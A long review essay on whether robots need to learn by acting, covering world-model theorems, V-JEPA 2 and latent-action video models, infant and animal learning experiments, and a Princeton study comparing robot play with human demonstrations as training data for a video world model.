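Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents that do act on their surroundings. Such an agent receives goals made up of several steps, and the theorem concerns goals of up to $n$ steps. Suppose that on all of these its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible agent. Then its policy alone determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error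 of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent either-or goals. In a simplified example, a stiff drawer opens on 30% of pulls, and the agent must commit to one of two goals for the next 100 pulls: the drawer opens more than $k$ times, or it opens $k$ times or fewer. A competent agent will prefer the first goal when $k$ is 10 and the second when $k$ is 50. It will switch near 30, so an observer can estimate the probability from the agent's choices without looking inside the network.

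The bound is loose for rare events. Suppose an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one ($\delta = 0.5$) on goals of up to 101 steps. If an outcome happens half the time, the agent's policy must contain that probability to within 10 percentage points. If an outcome happens 1% of the time, the permitted error is about 2 points, so the agent need not distinguish it from an impossible one. Richens and colleagues point out that such an agent need not learn low-probability transitions. An agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any transition probabilities.

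The original result applies to environments that have finitely many states, never change their rules and are fully visible to the agent. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, so nothing irreversible can happen, such as breaking a cup. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and to less general agents.

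The theorem also guarantees less than a full causal model. The model it guarantees covers the effects of each action, but it needn't include causal links between things the agent observes at the same moment. A robot could be good at moving a block and a towel without anyone being able to tell from its policy which one drags the other.

These theorems link ability to causal knowledge, but they don't establish where that knowledge came from. They therefore don't show that a capable language model must have learned its causal model from text, which would suggest that robots don't need to act. Nor do they show that robots must play to get the causal models they need. If a system trained only on video met the theorems' conditions, then video would have been enough. But Richens and Everitt state that an agent can't learn a causal model, however strong its incentive to do so, if its training data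 doesn't identify one.

Richens and colleagues' demonstration does not test passive learning either. They trained agents on recordings of random actions in a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. This is closer to motor babbling than to watching videos. The model the researchers recovered became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

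### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

The best-known attempt to learn mostly by watching is Meta's *V-JEPA 2*. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict an abstract summary of the missing parts instead of their pixels, so it could ignore details like the position of every leaf on a tree. The videos had no action labels, and Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the network's predictions do not directly account for the effects of an agent's actions.

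They then froze this network and trained a second one, with about 300 million parameters, on just under 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm from Droid, a public dataset. The researchers call the recordings "unlabeled" because the training used no information about the task or whether it succeeded. The recordings did include the gripper's position, angle and opening in every frame, and the change in these from one frame to the next served as the action. People had teleoperated the arm, so this was not autonomous play.

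The combined system, V-JEPA 2-AC, plans from a picture of the goal. If $z_k$ is the summary of the current image, $s_k$ the state of the gripper and $z_g$ the summary of the goal image, it searches for the actions $a_{1:T}$ that minimise

$$\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $P$ is the predicted summary after those actions. The arm carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

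Assran and colleagues tried this on real robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model pretrained on over a million robot recordings, then fine-tuned on all of Droid. Each system attempted each task ten times in each laboratory.

| Task on real robots | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
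| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results are good for 62 hours of robot data, and they seriously challenge the view that a robot must learn mainly by acting. But they don't isolate the contribution of video, because the models also differ in how they choose actions. Octo imitates, while V-JEPA 2-AC plans.

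A second comparison suggests that other things matter more than the amount of video. Assran and colleagues also used Droid to fine-tune Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. In one of the laboratories, Cosmos reached positions 80% of the time and grasped the box 20% of the time, but it never grasped the cup or picked up and placed either object. V-JEPA 2-AC did at least as well on every task there. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, and Cosmos considered a tenth as many candidates in each round, so slow planning may explain part of the gap.

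V-JEPA 2-AC also had help that a household robot would not have. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures along with the final one, and switched between them on a fixed schedule. This may be why the arm did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model had to infer which way "left" was for the arm. In one test, the correct move was 10 cm, but the model's top-rated move was about 5 cm in the right direction. Because the robot replanned after every step, errors like this mattered less in empty space than near an object.

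Researchers at Meta later trained a larger version on more varied images and video, and changed the training to preserve more local detail. With this version, the real arm grasped a cup in seven attempts in ten, up from six, and in eight when the model planned further ahead. Picking and placing still succeeded eight times in ten. Most of the remaining failures happened because the gripper closed too early, or opened slightly on the way and dropped the cup.

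*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) identifies another weakness in this family of models, a "blind spot" for velocity. V-JEPA 2-AC summarises each frame separately, and a still image of a rolling carrot looks much like an image of one at rest. The paper confirms the blind spot in officially released models and finds that representing pose and motion separately improves planning. It also tests the fix on images from a real robot.

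Other tests measure what a model has understood about the physical world from video, with no robot involved. When Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, it answered 84% of the questions correctly on PerceptionTest, a general test of video understanding. On Minimal Video Pairs, where a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both of two nearly identical clips, it scored 44.5%. That was a leading result for models of its size, but it still failed more than half the pairs. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) announced three new tests of this kind alongside the model.

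A high score on some video tests is weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of interventions. One of V-JEPA 2's best results was on a test of anticipating what a cook will do a second later. With five guesses, it named the right action about 40% of the time, a 44% relative improvement on the previous best model. But the cook knows which pan is hot and acts accordingly, so a model can predict the cook well without being able to predict what happens if a robot grabs a pan at random.

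### Guessing the missing actions

V-JEPA 2 learned about actions only from its robot recordings. Another approach is to try to infer actions from the video itself. The network creates its own short code, called a *latent action*, to represent whatever happened between two frames.

Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained such a system on ordinary YouTube videos. One network $g$ looks at consecutive frames, in summary form $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, and produces the code. A second network $p$ receives the code and the past frames, and has to predict the next one:

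$$z_t = g(s_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = p(s_{0:t}, z_t)$$

Putting the whole next frame into $z_t$ would make prediction trivial. To prevent this, the researchers limited how much the code could hold by adding noise to it, pushing most of its numbers towards zero, or allowing only a fixed list of codes. The fixed list is common in earlier work, but it was too crude for videos in which people dance or walk into a room. To test whether the code still contained the whole next frame, they spliced unrelated clips together. Such a code would have kept the prediction error low at the cut, but the error roughly doubled or worse.

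The codes carried over well between videos. When the researchers took the code for a man moving left and applied it to a video of a flying ball, the ball stopped and moved left too. YouTube videos don't all show the same kind of body, so the codes describe movement at a particular place in the picture. When a video showed two people, a walking code moved only the person standing where the original walker had been.

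Garrido and colleagues trained a small extra network on Droid to translate real robot arm commands into codes. The network needed the camera images as well as the commands, because the movement a command produces looks different from another angle. Without the images, it learned to output a code for no movement. When given both, the system planned arm movements towards a target position about as well as V-JEPA 2-AC, even though the system's world model had learned only from natural video. The researchers measured this on recordings of a real arm, and the task involved no grasping. Longer training improved planning, but more video had no clear effect.

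Besides the problem with moving backgrounds, latent actions can mix an action with its effect, because the network infers the code from the result. If a hand pulls a drawer and the drawer opens, the code may include the opening, and if the drawer sticks, the network may give the same pull a different code. This is a problem for a robot, which can choose to pull but not whether the drawer opens. Limiting the code's capacity reduces the problem but loses some real actions.

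*OnlyAct* (2026) describes a choice between action labels, which are precise but tied to one environment, and latent actions, which scale but need separate training. Its method tries to separate an action from its setting by training a network to give similar codes to the same motion in two different scenes, and dissimilar codes to other moments from the same video. This could keep features of the setting, such as a kitchen, out of the code for the action. It is less clear that it would separate the pull on a drawer from the drawer's opening.

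### What a little action data adds

In each of these systems, robot recordings link the robot's commands to changes that the video model already represents. Learning this link for movement through empty space takes very little data. V-JEPA 2-AC used about one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of video and reached its target every time. Garrido and colleagues didn't need to retrain their world model. *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* trained one model for simulated tasks on recordings with and without commands, by matching known commands to inferred actions.

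Tasks that involve contact are harder to learn than reaching. With the same 62 hours of data, the arm reached perfectly but failed to grasp the box three times in four. Video may teach a network what a held box looks like, but it seldom shows how far this gripper must open or what happens if it closes a moment too soon. Weight and friction are also mostly invisible until something touches the object.

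The second premise is therefore true only in a narrower form. A model can learn how to investigate causes from text and a great deal about how scenes change from video, but a robot still needs data about what its own commands do, especially at the moment of contact. That data doesn't have to come from play. Human operators collected the Droid dataset, which includes failures as well as successes, though they had little reason to fail on purpose.

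## What infants and animals learn by acting

People who argue for robot play often point to children, who learn to handle objects without watching a million hours of internet video or having an operator move their arms. *Exploring exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and Chan, 2020) notes that many machine-learning researchers show videos of children in their talks on exploration but often draw no further on developmental psychology. The comparison is still popular. *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology gave a simulated robot curiosity, and that it learned language twice as fast and made toddler-like grammar mistakes.

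The analogy with children supports the case for robot play only if children learn something by acting that they wouldn't learn by watching. Robots must also share whatever makes this possible in children.

### Walking and being carried

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on ten pairs of kittens. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lit carousel and the rest of the time in the dark. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements carried the other around in a small basket, so both saw much the same thing.

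Held and Hein then put the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked always stepped down on the shallow side. The carried kittens chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. They caught up after two days of moving freely in the light.

The carried kitten had something like video, while the walking kitten also had a record of its own actions. The simplest interpretation is that the video was not enough. But other researchers found the result hard to replicate, and *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a rival explanation, that the carried kittens were bored. Richard Walk, who co-invented the visual cliff, and his colleagues gave some immobile kittens toy cars to watch. Others could drive their own cart by lifting their heads to close a switch.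 Both groups later avoided the deep side, while kittens that had the same light but nothing to hold their attention did not. *Where Is the Action in Perception* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) points out that even these kittens could move their heads and eyes, so they weren't completely passive.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin also discuss the possibility that the carried kittens saw depth normally but hadn't learned to use what they saw to guide their legs. The kittens' fast recovery fits this explanation. It also resembles the training of V-JEPA 2, which needed relatively little robot data once it had learned from video.

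A later experiment from Held's laboratory makes it less likely that the carried kittens were simply timid. Each kitten saw with one eye while walking and with the other while being carried. It passed the cliff test when using the eye it had walked with and failed when using the other, although its legs and temperament were the same both times.

Held's team had also studied adults wearing prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Adults who walked around adapted, but those pushed in a wheelchair did not. Adults who steered the wheelchair themselves didn't adapt either, at least when tested on finding a direction on foot. Controlling their own movement wasn't enough because they had practised steering instead of walking. If robots are similar, an arm may not learn much about gripping from hours of pushing.

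In all these experiments the passive learner lacked information as well as control. Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to isolate the effect of control with 35 pairs of people. Each person held a device that turned distance into vibration, and each pair's devices were fixed to the same bar. One person moved the bar and the other's hand went with it, so their movements and sensations were nearly identical. They then judged which of two objects was wider. The experiment gave no evidence that controlling the bar improved perception, though several participants said they had used strategies that didn't involve perceiving space at all. If the same holds for robots, an arm could learn as much from another arm's log as from its own, provided that the log includes the movements and the arms are alike.

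### Velcro mittens

Researchers can give human infants extra practice at handling objects, though they can't deprive them of it. Amy Needham and colleagues (2002) worked with three-month-olds, who can't yet reliably grasp things. They gave the infants mittens with Velcro palms and toys with matching Velcro, so a clumsy swipe could pick up a toy. After about two weeks of short daily sessions, these infants explored objects in more sophisticated ways than infants without the training, even with the mittens off. But the comparison group had no special sessions, so the benefit could have come from the extra time with toys and attentive adults.

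Later studies gave the comparison infants ordinary mittens and let them watch adults move the toys. *Prehension Enrichment Experience Facilitates Motor and Perceptual-Cognitive Development in Early Infancy* describes 10 to 14 ten-minute sessions. Two months later, infants who had picked up toys themselves explored objects more than those who had watched. In *Sticky Mittens Early Motor Intervention Affects Infants' Object Preferences*, eight minutes of active practice shifted infants' looking towards a small cylinder, which is easier to handle, and away from a large one. In a randomised trial with 62 preterm infants, three weeks of practice increased mouthing and two-handed exploration more than watching a caregiver did.

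Daniela Corbetta and colleagues (2016) concluded that sticky mittens have no clear advantage for learning to reach when parents don't encourage the infant. The studies that did find a benefit mostly measured how much infants explored or where they looked, which is only indirect evidence of what they knew about cause and effect.

### Choosing what to try

Children also seem to choose actions that give them information. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy that appeared to do something impossible, such as pass through a solid wall or hang in the air without support. These infants preferred exploring that toy to exploring a new one, while infants who had seen the toy behave normally had no such preference. They also tended to explore it in ways that fit what they had seen, banging the toy that had passed through a wall and dropping the one that had floated. They learned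 more easily, too, that the surprising toy made a particular sound.

Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz (2011) gave preschoolers, about four and a half years old on average, a box that lit up and played music when certain beads touched it. Some children saw that every bead worked, and others saw that only some did. The children then watched a pair of joined beads set off the box. Those who had seen every bead work had nothing to find out, and almost none of them pulled the pair apart to test each bead separately. About half of the other children did. When the researchers glued the beads together, some children turned the pair on end so that only one bead touched the box.

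Adults also benefit from choosing their own tests. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar box. In some versions, the box responded only to a combination of objects. Adults usually struggle to work out this kind of rule by watching, but they did much better when they could choose which objects to test. They still needed more tests for these rules than for rules in which one object was enough. Some language models came close to human accuracy on the same task but often explored less efficiently.

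These experiments support the idea that choosing actions well makes learning faster, but not that a learner can learn without prior knowledge. An infant can't be surprised that a ball passed through a wall unless they already expect walls to stop balls. The preschoolers in Cook and colleagues' study knew before they began how common working beads were, and adults had designed a toy with very few things to try.

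### People and programs in the same game

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI agents in a less restricted setting, the video game Crafter, which resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. Players collect wood and stone, make tools, find food and fight monsters, and they have to discover for themselves how everything works. The 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes, with no goal or visible score. Children took over 1,300 actions on average and adults over 2,700.

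Each agent trained for a million time steps. One type earned rewards for reaching a wide variety of states, and another for moving from familiar states into unfamiliar ones. To check that the training worked, the researchers rewarded a third type for reaching the game's milestones, such as making a pickaxe. They trained 13 agents of each type.

Adults explored more successfully than both types of curious agent on every measure. Children covered more of the map than the agents that sought unfamiliar states, but otherwise did about as well. They did better than the variety-seeking agents on every measure except breadth, which measures how thoroughly a player completes the simpler milestones before the harder ones.

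Agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance, according to Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, an earlier version of the paper. At the human players' pace, a million steps would take about 55 hours.

Much of this gap may be due to what people knew beforehand. The agents started from scratch, while 92% of the children had played video games and 77% had played Minecraft. Minecraft experience made little difference, and the researchers gave the agents labels for objects instead of raw pixels to make the comparison fairer. But a nine-year-old also knows that axes cut wood and that monsters are dangerous. Adults also did better than children, which would be odd if the way children explore were the main advantage.

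Lidayan and colleagues also scored each player on the diversity of the states they reached, information gain (roughly, how new their actions were) and empowerment (control over what happened next). Adults who scored higher on any of these tended to explore more successfully. Among children, this was true of diversity and empowerment but not of information gain, perhaps because the children tried many things that had no effect.

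Lidayan and colleagues suggest that people explore partly to gain control. Exploration could also increase control, since a player who has made a pickaxe can do more. None of their agents sought control, because that reward takes too much computation at this scale. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested that reward in a much smaller simulated world with slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent that sought only control stayed in its starting state. One that sought only information discovered the most but often slid into the lava. An agent that sought both explored most of the world with fewer deaths per discovery.

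Some children in the Crafter study talked to themselves as they played. Those who mentioned goals more often, such as "I need meat!", tended to reach more milestones in each life (a correlation of 0.8). This is consistent with the Princeton team's approach of giving a playing robot many small tasks. But the result comes from only ten children, and the ones making progress may have had more goals to talk about.

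### Learning without doing

Being able to perform an action does not seem to be essential to understanding it. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) tested people born with absent or severely shortened arms in eight experiments. With some variation between individuals, the participants could recognise, predict and remember other people's arm and hand movements as well as anyone else.

This is good evidence that people can learn about an action by watching it. It's weaker evidence that they can learn by watching alone, because people born without arms still move around, and many handle objects with their feet. Besides recognising a grasp, a robot has to send the right commands to its own fingers, which the experiments didn't test.

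A study by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) challenges the idea that learning requires acting. They trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, including the speech the child heard. The network learned to match words to pictures without taking any actions. Given a word and four pictures, it picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

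The network was passive, but the child had decided where to look and what to pick up. Parents often talk about whatever their child is holding, so the child's activity may explain some of the video's value for learning. The test was also about naming things, and a network could learn the word "ball" this way without learning what happens when someone pushes one off a table.

### Where robots differ from children

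Animals start life with some abilities already in place. According to Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)*, chicks, lambs and young goats never crossed to the deep side, and they froze when an experimenter put them there. Chicks can walk within hours of hatching, so they have had little time to learn about heights. Kittens raised in the dark for their first 27 days behaved like other kittens after about a week of light. A week of experience is enough if evolution has already supplied most of what the animal needs. A robot inherits nothing like this, although pretraining on video and demonstrations may partly substitute for it. In that case, the analogy is a better reason to add play to other data than to replace that data with play.

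A learner's body also affects how much it can practice. Karen Adolph and colleagues (2012) filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months at play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. At that rate, six active hours a day would come to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls. Infants can tolerate this many falls because they are light, soft and close to the floor, and their bodies repair themselves. A metal robot that fell 100 times a day would need frequent repairs and might damage the floor.

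Infants also have caregivers, who hand them toys, name the toys, put them back within reach and take away dangerous objects such as scissors. In robotics terms, caregivers provide resets, labels and safety supervision all day. A robot with the same help would need an operator while it played, and its data would no longer be cheap to collect.

Infants also get far more practice than the Princeton arm did. An infant who is awake for 12 hours a day has had more than 4,000 waking hours by the first birthday. The arm's 30 hours of play equal two and a half of those days. However, engineers can combine the experience of many robots in a single network. A hundred arms could record 4,000 hours in under two days, but if they all played with the same bowl and carrot, the data would cover only those objects.

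## Robot play compared with human demonstrations as training data

Yin and colleagues suspected that video models get contact wrong mainly because of their training data. They trained separate copies of one video world model on demonstrations, human play and the Princeton arm's own play, and checked which copy best predicted what real objects did. Thirty hours of play was enough for this comparison, though it is far less than an infant gets in its first year.

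### Hallucinated success

*Hallucinated success* is a video model's prediction that an action works when it fails in reality. It can be hard to spot because the video may look perfect. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but a video model's prediction of the same attempt showed a clean lift. 爱范儿's *机器人运动会散场后，自变量给机器人建了一座虚拟训练场* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes "magnet" grasps, in which an object crosses a visible gap to reach the gripper.

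The usual explanation is *success bias*, meaning that the recordings contain too few failures because the people making them were trying to finish tasks. *VLAW* (2026) lists the resulting over-optimism as one of two major obstacles to good world models. The other is the difficulty of simulating frequent contact and soft objects.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a simple result that shows how demonstrations allow this mistake. Suppose an operator always takes the same action, $\pi(x)$, in situation $x$. Then for any predictor $f(x, a)$ that uses the action, there is another that ignores it,

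$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)),$$

and fits the recordings exactly as well. Nothing in the data favours the predictor that uses the action. A real network may still learn to use it, because it can generalise from similar situations in which the operator did something else. But the less the actions vary, the less it has to go on.

A world model that hallucinates success is a poor place to test or train robots. Bad policies will seem to work in tests, and during training a policy can earn rewards for grasps that would fail on a real table.

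### How the Princeton team trained its model

A VLA called pi-0.5 moved the arm. It was trained on Droid, a set of recordings also used for V-JEPA 2. Yin and colleagues gave the VLM a few patterns for instructions, such as putting one object on another. The VLM wrote some odd instructions, such as flipping a block upside down.

The team considered sending the arm wherever the world model was least certain, but found this hard to do reliably. The model would need frequent updates as data came in, and its uncertainty estimates could drift, which would complicate monitoring and safety. Varying the instructions needed no reward and kept the arm's movements close to those that robot policies normally make.

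The world model began as Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. Such a generator learns by removing noise. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to real frames, and the network, $\epsilon_\theta$, has to work out what that noise was:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t, t) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the noisy video and $t$ indicates how much noise it contains. The network generates a video by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The Princeton version also receives the arm's movements. It uses seven past frames to predict the next five, about a second of video, from three cameras at once. For longer predictions, it has to use its own output as input, so early mistakes can grow.

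Every copy started from the weights of Ctrl-World, an earlier world model already adapted to robots through training on Droid. The team then fine-tuned each copy on a different kind of data from its own laboratory.

Because so much of the play was near-repetition, a model trained on it can get good at common events and neglect the rare ones. In one version of the training, the team therefore moved gradually from ordinary events to unusual ones, an approach called a *curriculum*. It used CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers such that similar images get similar lists. The team grouped images from successful demonstrations into five clusters per task, with centres $c_k$, and scored each image $o$ from play by its distance to the nearest centre:

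$$d(o) = \min_k \lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(o) - c_k \rVert$$

They sorted the play data into five bands by this distance. At the start of training, half the samples came from the band most like a successful demonstration and 5% from the band least like one. By the end, these shares were 10% and 25%.

The curriculum depends on human demonstrations to define what is ordinary, so this version of the model did not learn from play alone. Yin and colleagues add that the curriculum's settings noticeably affected the model's quality.

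### Predictions by type of event

To test the models, the team collected 533 short clips of real attempts and sorted them by outcome: a success, a missed grasp, an object sliding, an object slipping out of the gripper, a soft object deforming, or a collision. Each model received the opening frames and the actions that followed, and predicted the remaining frames. The researchers compared these predictions with the real frames, mainly using two scores.

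*LPIPS* (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a neural network and measures how differently the network responds to them. Its designers calibrated it against people's judgements of which images look alike. Identical images score 0, so lower is better.

*SSIM*, the structural similarity index, needs no neural network. It compares small patches $x$ and $y$ from the same place in the two images:

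$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is how much its brightness varies, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is how closely the two patterns of light and dark match. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Higher scores are better, and identical images score 1.

Both scores average over the whole picture. A carrot covers few pixels, so a model that predicts the table and the arm correctly can score well even if it puts the carrot in the wrong place. Models with similar scores may therefore predict outcomes that differ in important ways.

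These are the LPIPS results from Yin and colleagues:

| Event | Demonstrations, 6 h | Human play, 6 h | Robot play, 6 h | Robot play, 30 h | Robot play with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
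| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.072 |

With six hours of each kind of data, models trained on robot play had 2% less error than models trained on demonstrations when predicting successes, 18% less for missed grasps, and 13% to 14% less for slides, slips and collisions. They also had better SSIM scores for every type of event. The larger gains on failures are what one would expect if demonstrations contain few failures and play supplies more of them.

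Increasing play from six hours to 30 somewhat unexpectedly reduced the error most for successes, by 13%. Results for missed grasps barely improved, and those for collisions got slightly worse on both LPIPS and SSIM. Perhaps the additional 24 hours contained mostly ordinary movement. The curriculum improved the collision score but lost the small gain on missed grasps.

Yin and colleagues report these scores without error bars, so differences of 0.002 may be noise. Other measures sometimes give different results. On PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel, robot play without the curriculum did slightly worse than demonstrations on collisions (24.61 against 24.67; higher is better).

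More variety in the training data seems to help, as do more hours. In a separate experiment, the team added more kinds of objects to the training data and tested the model on fruit and blocks it had never seen. The LPIPS error fell from 0.099 to 0.071 for the fruit and from 0.098 to 0.064 for the blocks. The first third of the added objects accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of these gains. This makes it less likely that a playing robot learns only about the few objects it already has, at least if someone keeps giving it new ones.

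### Predicting how well policies work

A world model can produce accurate one-second clips and still be wrong about whether a robot will finish its task. Yin and colleagues therefore built 18 policies of different quality by varying the network type and the amount and quality of the training demonstrations. They ran each policy 20 times on the real arm and 50 times inside each world model, where the policy responded to predicted images instead of camera images.

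Policies' success rates in the model trained on robot play had a correlation of 0.88 with their real success rates, so policies that did better in the model usually did better on the real arm. The two rates could still differ, and with 20 real trials, the measured rate for a policy that truly succeeds half the time will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. For several policies, the researchers also compared how attempts failed, and found that the model's mix of failures broadly matched the real one.

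A good correlation doesn't guarantee a match of that kind. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other world models, mostly on simulated tasks. The one that best tracked success rates had a correlation of 0.60 on a set of two-armed tasks, but only 0.05 for the stage at which policies failed. Repeating the original simulation gave 0.94 and 0.90, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The models also missed sudden drops in performance. Turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to zero, yet four of the seven models predicted an increase. A world model can therefore help engineers choose between policies even if it doesn't reliably show why a policy fails.

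Training on human play gave the worst result in the Princeton test of policies, and often led to blurry predictions. This is surprising, because it had worked better than training on demonstrations for predicting clips of missed grasps, deformations and collisions. Yin and colleagues suggest that variety can hurt if it doesn't resemble what robot policies do. For example, a person playing with a bowl may move the arm in ways that no policy would.

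Human play has had better results in other experiments. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained world models on about six hours of human play for each of six real tasks. On the four tasks they used to compare policies, the policies' scores in the world models correlated with their real scores at 0.85 to 0.99. Their problem was easier because each model covered only one task and they restricted the robot's movements in some tasks. They also didn't compare play with demonstrations.

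Hansen and Wang (2026) made that comparison in simulation in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They adapted a world model to ten unfamiliar tasks using 50 recordings per task, then used it to plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.362 after either human play or expert demonstrations, 0.325 after the program had sought out situations the model handled badly, and 0.228 after random actions. Combining all the sources gave the highest score, 0.390. Human play also led to the most accurate predictions of any single source, though half the test recordings for that measure were human play. The poor result at Princeton may therefore have more to do with how those operators played than with human play in general.

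### Training a policy inside the model

The Princeton team also used its world model to improve policies without running the arm. They started with policies trained on only five to ten demonstrations. These were *diffusion policies*, which turn random noise $w$ into an action, given what the robot senses, $s$:

$$a = g(s, w)$$

The team left $g$ unchanged and trained a small second network to choose $w$ so that the policy would more often produce a useful action. This avoids training a complicated generator by trial and error. The reward at each moment was the change in estimated progress towards finishing the task, $r_t = \hat{p}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{p}(s_t)$. Another network, trained on a few demonstrations, produced the estimates.

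On the real arm, success at taking a carrot out of a bowl or folding a towel rose by up to 65%. Yin and colleagues describe this in one place as a gain over the original policy, but elsewhere as a gain over training inside the model that had learned from demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 20 real attempts. The policies also learned ways to recover that went beyond their demonstrations, such as scooping.

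In the model trained on demonstrations, policies could earn rewards for actions that would fail in reality. This *model hacking* made training unstable and sometimes reduced success on the real arm. But in several runs, policies that exploited the model still worked well on the real arm, perhaps because the situations they exploited never came up in reality. Long training could also make a policy worse, because it adapted to small errors in the model. The team recommends using real trials to decide when to stop training early, so the method still requires some testing on the real arm.

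Wang and colleagues also used their simulators to collect new demonstrations, with people steering a simulated robot. Diffusion policies trained only on these demonstrations scored 87.9% on average, compared with 90.3% for policies trained on the same number of real ones. A world model based on play can evidently be good enough to train a policy, though the play in this case was human.

### Was it the play that helped?

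All the Princeton models had already learned from Droid's demonstrations, so six more hours of demonstrations added more of the same kind of data, while play added a new kind.

The play also needed a policy as capable as pi-0.5, which had itself learned from people. A much weaker policy would have produced many missed grasps but few slips, because a robot has to grasp an object before it can slip. Yin and colleagues list the need for a capable play policy as a limitation of their method.

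They write that play continues to improve the model at more than five times the scale at which demonstrations stop helping, but this claim needs more caution because they collected only six hours of demonstrations. Any levelling off must have appeared within those six hours, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would do with 30 hours of demonstrations. Another 24 hours might have improved it too, especially if the operator had been told to vary the objects and starting positions. Their graph also makes the gap look larger by showing only a narrow range of LPIPS scores.

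The test clips may have favoured robot play. Robot policies produced 436 of the 533 clips, and pi-0.5, the same kind of policy that did the playing, produced 122 of them. Robot play includes examples of the particular ways robots hesitate, overshoot and miss. Training on those examples is useful for a model that will be used to test robot policies, but it is a narrower advantage than a better understanding of physics.

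The experiment also lacks an important comparison with a robot that repeats the same few tasks instead of playing. Recordings of that robot would also contain failures and robot-like movements. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) describes the Princeton data as goal-directed recordings of a policy at work, and puts "play data" in quotation marks. If the model learned just as much from repeated attempts at fixed tasks, the benefit would come from letting the robot fail, and the varied instructions would matter less.

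Finally, all of this work was done in one laboratory, with one type of arm and a small number of objects on a table. The choice of video generator may also matter. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several generators as starting points for testing robot policies, and Stable Video Diffusion came last. A better generator might depend less on play data, or it might learn more from it.

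### Other attempts to fix the same mistake

No other group has repeated the Princeton comparison, but several have found that adding failures improves world models. Their methods don't require a robot to play. VLAW fine-tunes Ctrl-World on real attempts, including failures, by the policy it is meant to improve. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) combines successes with near-successes so that the model learns how small a difference can separate them. *WorldGuide* (2026) gets clumsy mistakes by disturbing a simulated robot and subtler ones from partly trained policies.

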